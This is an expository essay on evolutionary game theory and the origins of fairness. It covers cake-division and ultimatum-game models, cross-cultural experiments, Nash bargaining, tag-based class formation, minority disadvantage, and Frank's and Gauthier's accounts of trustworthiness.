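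Some additions to the model favor an even split. *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* (2022) has players decide whether to cooperate before bargaining over the proceeds, and finds both cooperation and fair division more likely in the combined game than in either game alone. A plausible reason is that people in a wasteful mixture earn so little that anyone with a decent alternative would stop cooperating. *Evolutionary Game Theory and the Origins of Fairness Norms* (2002) argues that selection between groups can reduce the models' sensitivity to their assumptions. A group that wastes a third of its food would presumably do worse than one that wastes none.

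Skyrms distinguishes between explaining how something could have happened and explaining why it had to. With random meetings, the demand game explains only how equal shares could have evolved, since other outcomes evolve in nearly two runs out of five. With enough sorting of every type, the game comes close to explaining why equal shares had to evolve, if the sorting is realistic. Skyrms calls his claim modest, and describes the result with sorting as perhaps "the beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice." The simulations justify about that much, but a stronger claim would need evidence about whom early humans dealt with and how much choice they had.

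Ernst thinks the project can survive these objections (*Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, 2005). His earlier *Explaining the social contract* (2001) found the models highly sensitive to the processes they simulate, and proposed simulating the kinds of groups our ancestors lived in. The later paper addresses the choice of game, which can determine the result when a modeller uses only one. Asking for half does well in the cake problem, but cooperation dies out in a prisoner's dilemma when players are paired at random and play only once.

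Ernst proposes testing an explanation on a class of "fairness games". Each has an unfair outcome that rational players might reach and a fair outcome that is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If one mechanism made the fair outcome more likely in all of these games, it would matter less which game our ancestors played. Ernst's main candidate is a tendency for players to meet others who use the same strategy, although he accepts that greedy players would try to avoid each other. Fixed neighbours make a big difference in the cake problem but hardly any in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

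So far this is a plan for research, and the definition of a fairness game has a gap. Ernst takes Pareto efficiency to pick out the even split in bargaining games. But a split of nine slices to one is also Pareto efficient, since the person with one slice can gain only if the other loses, so we can't use efficiency to determine which division is fair.

### Splitting evenly and thinking it fair

We can't learn this from Skyrms's model either, because "fair" there is only a name for asking for half. Kitcher points out that a greedy newcomer to a fair population gets nothing and soon dies out, but the model doesn't explain why anyone would resent the newcomer. The others might see a greedy demand as just another conflict of interest. People have a concept of justice only if they distinguish someone who takes more than a fair share from someone who merely gets in their way.

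People can also split things evenly without thinking about fairness. Barrett and colleagues suggest that players in the laboratory may reason that the other person is just like them and will do whatever they do, in which case asking for half is the best choice. Thinking about fairness can also lead people to prefer an uneven split, for example when one person needs the cake more or did more of the work to make it.

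The model doesn't represent how people feel about unequal demands, so its dynamics would be the same in a population where nobody minded when somebody asked for two-thirds. Once equal division has become a habit, people plausibly come to expect it and resent anyone who demands more, which fits Bicchieri's view that norms rest on expectations. Models in which selection acts on what people care about, and not just on what they demand, address those feelings more directly.

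### Interchangeable players

The simulations that favour equal shares treat the players as interchangeable. No player has a fixed role, so one who habitually demands two-thirds will eventually meet another who does the same. Skyrms calls this the "Darwinian veil of ignorance", because a strategy succeeds or fails regardless of who uses it. Two players who make the same demand can divide the whole cake only if each demands half.

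O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, explains that unequal demands do badly in the simple model because nobody can tell which of two people is supposed to ask for more, so cake is wasted. Visible group membership solves that problem. When people with one tag ask for two-thirds and people with the other ask for a third, as can happen in the model by Axtell, Epstein and Young, no cake is wasted, and anyone in the second group who asks for half gets nothing. This arrangement is as stable as the even split, and it can arise even if neither group is stronger, richer or larger than the other.

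## Why make fair offers to someone who would accept less?

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of, say, ten coins, and a responder can only accept it or leave both players with nothing. A responder who cares only about coins will accept one, since the alternative is none, and a proposer who knows this will offer one and keep nine. In experiments, most proposers offer far more than that, and responders often refuse low offers.

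An even split can also be an equilibrium. If the responder plans to refuse anything less than five coins, the proposer can do no better than offer five, and the responder loses nothing by planning this. The same is true of any other minimum. Game theorists usually dismiss these equilibria because they depend on a threat that a self-interested responder would not carry out. They prefer the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best choice at every point where that player might have to act. An explanation of fair offers therefore has to include why responders would carry out the threat, or why proposers would believe it.

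### Offers and refusals

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, using sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk reports in *Bargaining experiments* that the average offer was 37% of the sum, and seven of the 21 proposers offered half. When people played again a week later, the average fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused five of the 21 offers. Even with experience, proposers on average offered far more than the minimum.

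Researchers have since run thousands of experiments, and Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that proposers offer 40% to 50% on average and most often offer half. Offers are this high partly because the money is a windfall. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, so that players had paid for their positions, proposers offered about a third and hardly anyone split the money evenly.

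Responders also consider what else the proposer could have done. *Fairness overrides reputation* describes experiments in which the proposer chose between two divisions of ten dollars, one of which gave the responder two. Responders refused the two dollars much more often when the alternative was an even split than when it was ten dollars for the proposer and nothing for them.

Almost all the early participants were university students. To find out whether other people behave the same way, twelve field researchers ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, for stakes worth at least a day's wages. The table gives some results from *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005).

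| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

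Students refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Machiguenga, Quichua and Tsimane responders accepted nearly everything, much as self-interested people would. Proposers in these societies still offered a quarter or more, though a much smaller offer would probably have succeeded. They may have been generous, or cautious because they did not know how responders would react.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), an earlier report on the project, ranked the societies by how much people gain from working with others outside the family and by how much they rely on markets. Together, the two rankings accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers. The relationship is strong, but it rests on few societies and on the researchers' own rankings.

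Henrich and colleagues suspect that people treated the game like a familiar situation. Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to find and share, and Aché proposers offered nearly half even though nobody refused an offer. Among the Au and Gnau, a large gift puts the recipient in the giver's debt, and responders there refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. If this is right, people's offers and refusals reflect habits they brought to the game, and we still need to explain how those habits could have spread.

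### A reputation for refusing

A responder who rejects low offers may get better ones later. *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) shows that fairness evolves if proposers can learn something about which deals a responder has accepted.

*Deterministic theory of evolutionary games on temporal networks* describes a simplified version of the ultimatum game, called the mini-ultimatum game, which allows only a high offer and a low one. Suppose there are ten coins, the high offer is four and the low offer is one. At first, everyone offers four and refuses one. A newcomer who would accept one coin is never offered so little, so they do as well as everyone else, and such people can become common by chance. A proposer who offers four keeps six coins, while one who offers one keeps nine if the responder accepts. Low offers therefore pay better once more than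 two-thirds of responders would accept them. As low offers spread, people who refuse them lose a coin each time, and fair offers disappear.

Now suppose that proposers who normally offer four find out, in a fraction $w$ of meetings, that the responder has a habit of accepting one, and then offer only one. From these proposers, a responder with that habit gets $4 - 3w$ coins on average, while one who always refuses low offers gets four. If a share $s$ of proposers offer one coin to everybody, refusing pays when

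$$3w(1-s) > s.$$

If proposers never find out whether a responder accepts low offers, refusing such offers can't benefit the responder. But if proposers find out in one meeting in ten, refusing leaves the responder better off as long as fewer than about 23% of proposers always make the low offer. If they find out half the time, the limit rises to 60%.

*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* finds that fair offers can prevail in the long run even when observing past refusals takes time or money, because responders who always reject unfair offers become known as tough bargainers.

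I assumed a high offer of four coins in my example, but three would have worked too. Reputation can explain why responders hold out for more than the minimum, but it does not explain why so many people think half is the right amount.

### Learning with mistakes

Fair offers can also survive without reputations if responders are slow to learn that refusing is a mistake. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulated this with a pie of 40 units. Each proposer had a fixed offer and each responder a minimum acceptable offer, and strategies spread by the replicator dynamics. In every period, a small fraction of people mistook the game for another and picked a strategy at random. The table shows where offers settled when 1% of proposers made this mistake.

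| Responders who made the mistake | Final offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 1 |

A responder who would refuse an offer of five loses nothing unless someone makes that offer. Once low offers are rare, there is little pressure on responders to become less demanding, and random mistakes keep some demanding responders in the population. Even a small share of them can deter proposers from making low offers. A proposer who offers nine keeps 31, and one who offers eight keeps 32 if the responder accepts. Cutting the offer from nine to eight lowers the proposer's average earnings if more than one responder in 32 would refuse eight.

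Gale and colleagues argue that responders would make more mistakes than proposers because people pay less attention when less is at stake. When offers are close to the minimum, a responder stands to gain or lose about one unit, while a proposer stands to lose 39. When Gale and colleagues made the rate of mistakes depend on the stakes, offers settled at nine under all sixteen settings they report.

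Nine out of 40 is just over a fifth, but Gale and colleagues caution against attaching much importance to that number, since different assumptions about the mistakes give different results. The simulations do not lead to even splits, and the outcome hardly changed even when up to 95% of the people who misread the game fell back on splitting evenly. Gale and colleagues suggest that people learn their norms in everyday bargaining, where power is less lopsided, and bring them into the laboratory. They also expect offers to fall to the minimum eventually, but only after far longer than any experiment lasts.

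When proposers are less certain what responders will accept, the best offer can rise to half. Suppose responders' minimums are spread evenly between nothing and the whole sum. An offer of a share $x$ succeeds with probability $x$, so the proposer's expected share is $x(1-x)$, which is largest when $x$ is one half. Such a spread could persist under weak selection, where success has little effect on which strategies people copy. Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015) found that weaker selection generally favoured fairer strategies in their simulations in *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) also studied fairness under uncertainty in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, and Rand told Reuell (2013), in *When fairness prevails*, that in an uncertain world "it actually becomes optimal to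 be fair".

The experimental evidence for this is mixed. In an experiment by Rand and colleagues, people who were less certain how well others were doing both offered and demanded more, but people who saw others as inconsistent offered more without demanding more. A larger problem is that models of this kind imply that the most common minimum acceptable offer is close to zero and higher minimums are progressively rarer, which is not the pattern in laboratory experiments. They also do not explain why responders refuse two dollars more often when the proposer could have offered five, because responders in these models react only to the size of the offer.

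### Somewhere else to go

Refusing makes more sense if the responder can find another partner. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, distinguish partner control, in which people punish a bad partner by retaliating, from partner choice, in which they leave for a better one. Their example is cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheat by eating the larger fish's mucus. A larger fish that is cheated swims off to another cleaner and need not care whether the first one suffers.

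Suppose people in a large camp gather honey in pairs. One climbs the tree while the other keeps the bees away with smoke. Each pair collects ten combs, and the climber decides how many to hand over. Everyone can do both jobs and does each about half the time, and changing partners takes no time. Whatever split is customary, people average five combs a trip. If Ann climbs and offers Ben two combs, he does better to leave and find another partner, with whom he can expect five. Ann has no reason to offer more than five, because she can also expect five with someone else. So they divide the honey equally, even though Ann alone makes the offer.

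If Ben injures his leg and no other climber will take him, his alternative is to gather berries worth two combs on his own. He can still help Ann as well as before, so they still collect ten combs. Ann can now offer two and keep eight, and Ben does no better by refusing. If another camp then offers him four, Ann must offer four as well.

| Ben's best alternative | Ann's alternative | Ann's lowest acceptable offer to Ben | What Ann keeps |
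|---|---|---|---|
| Another pair, worth 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Another camp, worth 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Berries, worth 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

If Ben has only the berries, any offer from two to five leaves both at least as well off as they would be apart. Ann gets the whole gain because only she can make an offer. Formal theories of bargaining cover the case where both can. Difficulty in changing partners, like having poor alternatives, lowers the offer Ben will accept. If he were healthy but finding a new partner took time worth one comb, he would accept four instead of five.

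Partner choice also accounts for some unequal divisions that people consider fair. Suppose Ann must work three days on a job and Ben one, and together they get 20 honeycombs. If each could earn five a day elsewhere, Ann won't accept less than 15 and Ben won't accept less than five, so they divide the combs in proportion to their work. By similar reasoning, Baumard and colleagues argue that a talented person, who raises the output of any team, can insist on more. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, replies that an essential feature of human fairness is that people sometimes set merit aside to help those in need. Greater need does not by itself give anyone better alternatives.

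Experiments show that people choose partners partly for their fairness. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016), people chose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they shared. When both partners were equally fair, people usually chose the richer one. But they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was liable to change. This preference makes sense if fairness predicts what a partner will share later better than current wealth does.

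Competition for partners can also produce very unequal results. Falk describes an experiment in which nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the best. The offers averaged \$8.90 out of \$10 at first and soon rose to almost the full amount. A proposer who offered half would have lost to someone who offered more. So partner choice leads to equal shares only if both sides have equally good alternatives.

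The Hadza are a difficult case for the theory. Baumard and colleagues cite them as evidence that our ancestors could choose their partners, because Hadza people move between camps so easily that quarrels often end with somebody leaving. Yet Hadza proposers offered only 33% on average, and 27% in small camps. The game was not a direct test, since nobody could change partners within it, but if easy movement had made equal sharing a habit, one would expect offers closer to half. According to Henrich and colleagues, many Hadza hunters try to avoid sharing meat and share it only because they fear gossip and ostracism.

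### What each mechanism requires

The three mechanisms depend on different conditions, so they could operate in different places.

| | Reputation | Noisy learning | Partner choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observation** | Proposers must sometimes learn what a responder has accepted | Nobody has to observe a particular person's past | Useful for finding good partners, but people can also leave after a bad offer |
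| **Memory** | Someone must remember or record past deals | People need only learn which strategies tend to pay | People need to know roughly what they could earn elsewhere |
| **Alternative partners** | Responders need future proposers but don't have to be able to choose among them | Not needed | Essential |
| **Where offers tend to go** | The least that responders are known to accept | A level that proposers can't profitably undercut | What the responder could earn elsewhere |

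Reputation and partner choice can each encourage fair offers without the other. In a village that nobody can leave, people can't choose new partners, but they may know exactly who accepted a bad deal. A worker in a city full of employers who never share information about workers can turn down a low wage and look elsewhere without having any reputation. Several mechanisms may have contributed to the habit of making fair offers, and we can't tell from offers in an anonymous experiment how much each contributed.

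All three depend on the responder's ability to make the proposer lose something by refusing. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick removed that ability in what they called the impunity game, where a responder who refused still got nothing but the proposer kept the share they had claimed. Falk reports that in the last five rounds, every proposer made the offer that a self-interested person would make.

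## What do bargainers agree on when their power is unequal?

In the honey example, Ann could keep eight of the ten combs after Ben hurt his leg, but only because she alone made an offer. If both can make offers, Ann might end up with anywhere from five to eight combs, and we need a theory to predict where in that range they will settle.

### Splitting the surplus

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, starts from the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If an agreement gives them $x$ and $y$, and they would get $d_1$ and $d_2$ without one, they choose the possible division with the largest value of

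$$(x-d_1)(y-d_2).$$

Suppose a strong side and a weak side can share ten units. Without an agreement, the strong side gets 6 and the weak side gets 1, so agreeing creates a surplus of 3. The Nash bargaining solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If the strong side takes $s$ of the surplus, that product is $s(3-s)$, which is largest when $s$ is 1.5. The strong side therefore gets 7.5 and the weak side gets 2.5. The strong side would refuse an equal split of 5 each, since it can get 6 without an agreement.

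When both sides value each unit equally, the strong side's share is $5 + (d_1-d_2)/2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what the strong and weak sides would get without an agreement. A side gains half a unit for every extra unit it could get without an agreement, and also for every unit by which it can worsen the other side's alternative. If the strong side could credibly threaten to burn the weak side's one unit whenever talks failed, they would agree on 8 and 2, and the threat would not be carried out. O'Connor explains in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* that Nash soon extended the model to include such threats. If a charity instead promised the weak side three units should talks fail, they would agree on 6.5 and 3.5. If the strong side could get nine units alone and the weak side could still get one, there would be no surplus to share.

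Nash didn't assume that people multiply their gains together. He listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, and proved that only this rule meets them all:

- No other available agreement is better for both sides.
- If the two sides are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- The scale used to measure each person's preferences makes no difference.
- Taking away options that the two would not have chosen does not change what they choose.

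The condition about interchangeable positions represents equal skill at bargaining. The strong side therefore gets 7.5 units because of what it could get without a deal, not because it bargains better. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes another way to reach the same result. In a game that Ariel Rubinstein devised, two players take turns proposing divisions until one accepts. As the players become more patient, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

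Other theorists prefer different rules. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the condition about removing options, and under their rule each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The egalitarian solution gives both sides equal gains. All three rules give 7.5 and 2.5 in the example above, but they can differ in other cases. Suppose Ann and Ben each get nothing without a deal, and Ben can carry only five of the ten combs. Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule still give them five each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Ann about 6.7 and Ben about 3.3, because she could have gained ten and he could have gained only five. If Ben could carry all ten but each comb did Ann twice as much good, the egalitarian rule would give her about 3.3 and him about 6.7 so that they benefited equally. The other two rules don't depend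 on comparing how much good things do different people, so they would give five each. Even the egalitarian rule equalizes gains rather than totals, so the strong side keeps the advantage of the six units it could get without a deal.

Fear of ending up with nothing also weakens a bargainer. Kıbrıs describes a negotiation where one side is indifferent to risk and the other is cautious, with satisfaction that grows with the square root of its share. If these two had ten units to divide and would get nothing without a deal, the cautious one would get 3.3 under Nash's rule and 3.8 under either of the others. Someone who can't afford to lose a deal may therefore do worse than someone who can, even if both would get nothing without it.

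### Do populations learn to divide this way?

Nash's theory assumes that bargainers are highly rational and know each other's preferences. Bruner (2020), in *Nash, bargaining and evolution*, studied evolving populations instead. In problems more complicated than dividing a windfall from identical positions, he found that these populations strongly tended to reach divisions consistent with Nash's solution.

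An example shows why this could happen. Suppose many strong and weak people meet in pairs to share ten units. As before, the strong get 6 and the weak get 1 if they don't agree. Half the people on each side follow a custom that gives 7.5 to the strong and 2.5 to the weak, and the other half follow one that gives 8.5 and 1.5. The table shows how much more each demand earns, on average, than no agreement would.

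| | Demand | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong side** | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| | 8.5 | 1.25 |
| **Weak side** | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| | 1.5 | 0.5 |

On both sides, people who follow the 7.5 and 2.5 custom do better, so others start to copy them. The same happens if the rival custom is 6.5 and 3.5, because then it is the weak people who risk too much by holding out for 3.5. People therefore tend to settle on 7.5 and 2.5, but they won't always, because if nine in ten weak people already asked for only 1.5, strong people would do better to ask for 8.5. Bruner also found that it matters whether a problem is "comprehensive", which roughly means that people can always end up with less, down to what they would get without an agreement.

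The even split in the earlier cake-division results is also Nash's solution when two people have equally good alternatives. Much the same process that favoured it could therefore favour unequal shares between people whose alternatives differ.

Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, apply this idea to academics who must divide the work and credit for a joint project. A failed collaboration hardly affects an established professor but may ruin a graduate student's career. In their models, the group with the better disagreement point is more likely to get the larger share. People who do well working alone are also less likely to end up with a poor deal. O'Connor adds that these advantages compound, since a group that gets more now can bargain from a stronger position later. In *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor), even people who have as much power as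 anyone else can end up disadvantaged because their group includes some weaker members.

### Classes based on nothing

Visible tags can lead to unequal shares between groups even if neither has more power. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates this with agents who play the Nash demand game, each demanding 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. An agent remembers what its recent partners demanded and usually makes the demand that would have done best against them, but occasionally chooses at random. Half the agents carry a dark tag and half a light one, and each agent remembers dark and light partners separately.

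The simulated society had 100 agents, each of which remembered twenty encounters and chose at random 20% of the time. The outcome depended on the random starting point. In one run, nearly everyone was splitting equally after 150 periods. In another, after 225 periods, agents with the same tag (dark or light) were splitting equally, but dark agents were demanding 70% from light ones, who settled for 30%. In a third, after 260 periods, dark agents dominated light ones and split equally among themselves, while light agents kept clashing with each other.

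Once such a custom exists, a light agent does worse by asking for half than by asking for 30% if more than 40% of dark partners demand 70%. A dark agent has a reason to stop demanding 70% only if at least six of its last twenty light partners asked for half, assuming the others asked for 30%. Random choices would produce only one or two requests for half in twenty. The light agents could overturn the custom by refusing together, but they cannot organize in the model.

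In the very long run, rare mistakes favour equal division both within and between groups, as in Young's earlier analysis, provided that memories are long and the population is large enough. But even without tags, ten agents who remember thirteen encounters and choose at random 10% of the time need more than 100,000 periods on average to move from constant disputes to equal division. Class systems lasted so much longer that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure their duration, so the long-run result offers little reassurance for any real society.

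O'Connor, in *The Origins of Unfairness*, applies this kind of reasoning to gender, race and religion. Many tasks go better if people take different roles, as when one person leads and another follows. A visible category such as gender is a convenient way to decide who does what. If one role brings greater benefits and people specialize, the advantage accumulates. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, O'Connor argues that any gendered division of labour is partly a convention and could have been different, even where it matches typical physical differences. Unequal power can then make the inequality worse. In societies that depended on big-game hunting or ploughing, men could restrict women's access to food, which would have lowered women's disagreement point. O'Connor suggests that this is why such societies developed greater inequality between men and women.

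### When one group is small

The tagged groups in the simulations by Axtell and colleagues were the same size, so either could have gained the advantage. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, found that a difference in size alone can put the smaller group at a disadvantage. He used the replicator dynamics and let people demand four, five or six units out of ten. They could make different demands of partners inside and outside their own group. When the groups were equally large, they settled on an even split with each other in almost 60% of runs, and each group got the larger share in about half of the rest. When the minority made up only 1% of the population, the majority got six and the minority four in about 62% of runs, and the reverse happened in less than 7%.

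A small group can end up with less because its members deal mostly with the large group. If 20% of the population are green and 80% are blue, and people meet at random, a green person deals with the other group four times as often as a blue person does. Green people therefore have more to gain from adapting to the other group, and they adapt faster. Early on, when nobody knows what to expect, asking for four is often the best choice because it is safe. Green people learn this quickly, and blue people then learn they can ask green people for six. Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect, after a biological theory that the slower of two species evolving together can end up with more of the benefits.

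Quick adaptation is harmful only if it leads people to ask for less. The table shows how many units someone would get, on average, if their partner were equally likely to make each of three demands.

| Possible demands | Ask for the least | Ask for 5 | Ask for the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 3, 5 or 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

When bargainers can demand two, five or eight, demanding eight yields more than demanding two, so fast learners have less reason to give in. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, found that the minority then has a slight advantage, although an even split is the most likely outcome. In her simulations, the majority's advantage was strongest when the possible demands were closest together. With demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, a large enough majority was almost certain to get more, but only by one unit. Group size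 alone therefore explains small inequalities better than large ones.

Adding some realistic features to the models makes larger inequalities more likely. When O'Connor made agents cautious about risk, minorities did worse than majorities even with demands of two, five and eight. She cites survey evidence that people with fewer assets are more cautious, so a poor minority would be especially vulnerable. Suspicion of strangers also increases the majority's advantage. In simulations with demands of three, five and seven and a 10% minority, the majority ended up with seven units in about 20% of runs if agents made random demands the first time they met the other group, and in about 85% if they always started by demanding the most.

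If members of both groups prefer to interact with their own group, minority members suffer fewer unequal bargains, but Bruner found that the unequal custom is just as likely to arise. In the example with green and blue people, a moderate preference might reduce the share of meetings with the other group from 80% to 64% for green people and from 20% to 16% for blue people, so the share for green people would still be four times as large. The effect depends on how people learn. It disappears if the same fraction of each group switches to its best response in every round, because then both groups adapt equally fast. O'Connor's agents also choose best responses, but each one responds to its own memories, and minority members collect memories of the other group faster.

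Being in the minority can even help a group get the outcome it prefers. Bruner simulated two groups who want to meet each other but prefer different places, a coffeehouse and a teahouse. When one group made up 5% of the population, the two settled on the minority's favourite place in over 64% of runs. For coercive bargaining, however, Amadae and Watts (2022) found in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* that majorities have the advantage when the level of conflict is high.

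Wealth, like size, can slow a group's learning. Bruner and O'Connor found that a group with more income from elsewhere also tends to get more from its bargains. This departs from Nash's solution, where income that people receive whether or not they reach an agreement makes no difference if they value each unit equally. The departure is probably because strategies spread in proportion to their relative success. For someone with no other income, getting six units is 50% better than getting four, but for someone who already has twenty, it is only about 8% better. The richer group therefore has less reason to change its habits, so the poorer group adapts to it.

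### A test with real people

Aydin Mohseni, Cailin O'Connor and Hannah Rubin tested the minority effect with 112 people in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*. Each of the fourteen sessons had six majority members and two minority members, who bargained only with members of the other group. Minority members played in all 100 rounds, and majority members played in about a third of them. Participants did not know that there were groups. In each round, each player asked for four or six units, and both got nothing if both asked for six. The researchers left out five because people in experiments strongly prefer equal splits. Participants' payment depended partly on the results of these rounds.

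At first, the two groups behaved almost identically. In the last twenty rounds, minority members chose the lower demand 69% of the time and majority members chose it 50% of the time. The minority chose the lower demand more often in nine of the fourteen sessions. The reported p-value of 0.04 seems to come from a test for a difference only in the predicted direction. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.08. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right. The experiment is some evidence that group size can affect who gives way, but it doesn't show whether the effect would survive if people could split things equally.

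### Fair, or only stable?

Nash described his solution as a "fair bargain", but he was trying to predict what rational people would agree on. Kıbrıs points out that an arbitrator could also use a bargaining rule to recommend an agreement. A rule that predicts agreements well might still be a bad basis for recommending them.

John Rawls thought that dividing things according to people's ability to threaten each other was not a conception of justice. In a passage quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), he writes that the conditions for a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in a society over time. On this view, a fair procedure should disregard the strong side's six units.

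One reply is that a rule has to be worth following for everyone it applies to. If justice is a matter of mutual advantage, it can't require the strong side to accept five units when it could have six without any agreement. This is a reasonable argument against the even split, but it doesn't establish that 7.5 and 2.5 is fair, because a division of 6.1 and 3.9 would also leave both sides better off than no agreement. People can accept that both sides must gain and still disagree about who should get the surplus.

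A more serious problem is that Nash's solution depends only on the possible payoffs and on what each side gets without an agreement, regardless of where those payoffs come from. The strong side might have six units if talks fail because it saved them, or because it will seize the weak side's harvest. Nash's solution is 7.5 and 2.5 in both cases, but hardly anyone would think the two outcomes equally fair. This is a good reason not to treat the solution as a definition of fairness, however well it predicts what people will do.

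The models with tags raise a different problem, because neither group has a better alternative and the inequality is an accident of history or group size. Mohseni and colleagues use this against Robert Nozick's view that a distribution is just if it came about through just steps, such as voluntary exchange. Every bargain in the models is voluntary, yet people with one tag can end up with much less. They conclude that one can't both accept Nozick's view and hold that race and gender should not be important in determining what people get. Committed followers of Nozick could accept this and give up the claim about race and gender.

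The reviewer of *The Origins of Unfairness* worries that explaining inequality as a result of ordinary learning might excuse oppressors, because it may seem that nobody is to blame and that the result is unequal but not unjust. The reviewer answers that members of privileged groups still choose to take advantage of unfair conventions. That seems right for real people, who can notice that a custom is unfair and decide not to profit from it, although the agents in the simulations cannot.

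People may also come to regard an unequal custom as fair. In the society with dark and light agents, everyone expects light agents to settle for 30%, and on Bicchieri's account, shared expectations do much to sustain a norm. A child who grew up there might learn that 30% was a light person's proper share. To criticize the custom, people would need a standard that does not depend on what everyone expects. For example, they could ask whether they would accept the custom if they did not know which tag they would have, an idea that Binmore also uses in his theory of fairness.

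## Does selection favour agents who care about fairness?

In most of the models so far, people demand half the cake or refuse a low offer out of habit, and the habit spreads if it benefits them. But real people also want things to be fair, and they sometimes give up money because of it. Selection might eliminate this desire, since a purely selfish person would keep the money. The desire could survive if other people can detect it, if people who have it tend to meet each other, or if it makes them better bargainers.

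### The advantage of blushing

Suppose Ann has ten coins, and Ben knows how to turn them into twenty. He promises to give her thirteen if she lends him the ten. They will never meet again, and nobody else will hear what happened. Once Ben has the twenty coins, he does best to keep them all. If Ann expects this, she won't lend him anything, and he gets nothing instead of seven. If she cares only about her average return, she will lend when she is at least 77% sure that he will keep his word. Ben would therefore be better off as someone who couldn't bear to cheat her, provided she could tell he was that kind of person.

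The economist Robert Frank built a theory of moral emotions on cases like this. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he notes that a blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but that being known to blush can be a great advantage when a situation requires trust. Guilt commits Ben to an action that will look unattractive once he has the money, and Ann learns of the guilt from his blush.

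In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers described a longer route to sincerity, which Pinker (2008) summarizes. Once people trade favours, they prefer partners who return large favours to partners who return the smallest they can get away with. Appearing generous then helps people attract partners, so some exaggerate their generosity, and others get better at spotting them. Eventually the most effective way to appear generous under close scrutiny is to be generous. Pinker does not expect everyone to become sincere, because grudging reciprocators can get by with fewer and worse partners, and outright cheats can survive by exploiting the unwary.

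Both arguments are weakest in assuming that people get better at detecting deception as others get better at deceiving. Collins, in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts that emotions are very hard to fake, since many psychopaths manage to seem trustworthy. Such people may fail to take over because their victims eventually find them out and tell others, but in that case reputation keeps people honest, and visible signs of emotion such as blushing matter less. Frank's own model allows cheats and honest people to coexist. Cheats do well when nearly everyone is honest, because few people bother to look closely at a stranger, but as cheats become common, people look more closely and honest people do better again.

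### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier argued that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy, and he turned this idea into a theory of rational choice. Straightforward maximisers always do whatever brings the most benefit. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people who seem likely to cooperate too, even when cheating would benefit them more. Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that Gauthier assumes people can change how they make decisions, and asks which kind of decision-maker it would be rational to become. The answer depends on people being at least "translucent", meaning others have a reasonably good chance of telling which kind they are.

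How good a chance they need can be worked out for a one-off prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognize each other and cooperate with probability $p$, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator, and gets cheated, with probability $q$. The average payoffs are

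$$W_{\text{constrained}} = 1 + 2rp - (1-r)q, \qquad W_{\text{straightforward}} = 1 + 4rq.$$

Everyone can count on 1 point from mutual defection. Cooperation adds 2 points, being cheated costs 1, and cheating someone adds 4. Constraint therefore pays when

$$\frac{p}{q} > 2 + \frac{1-r}{2r}.$$

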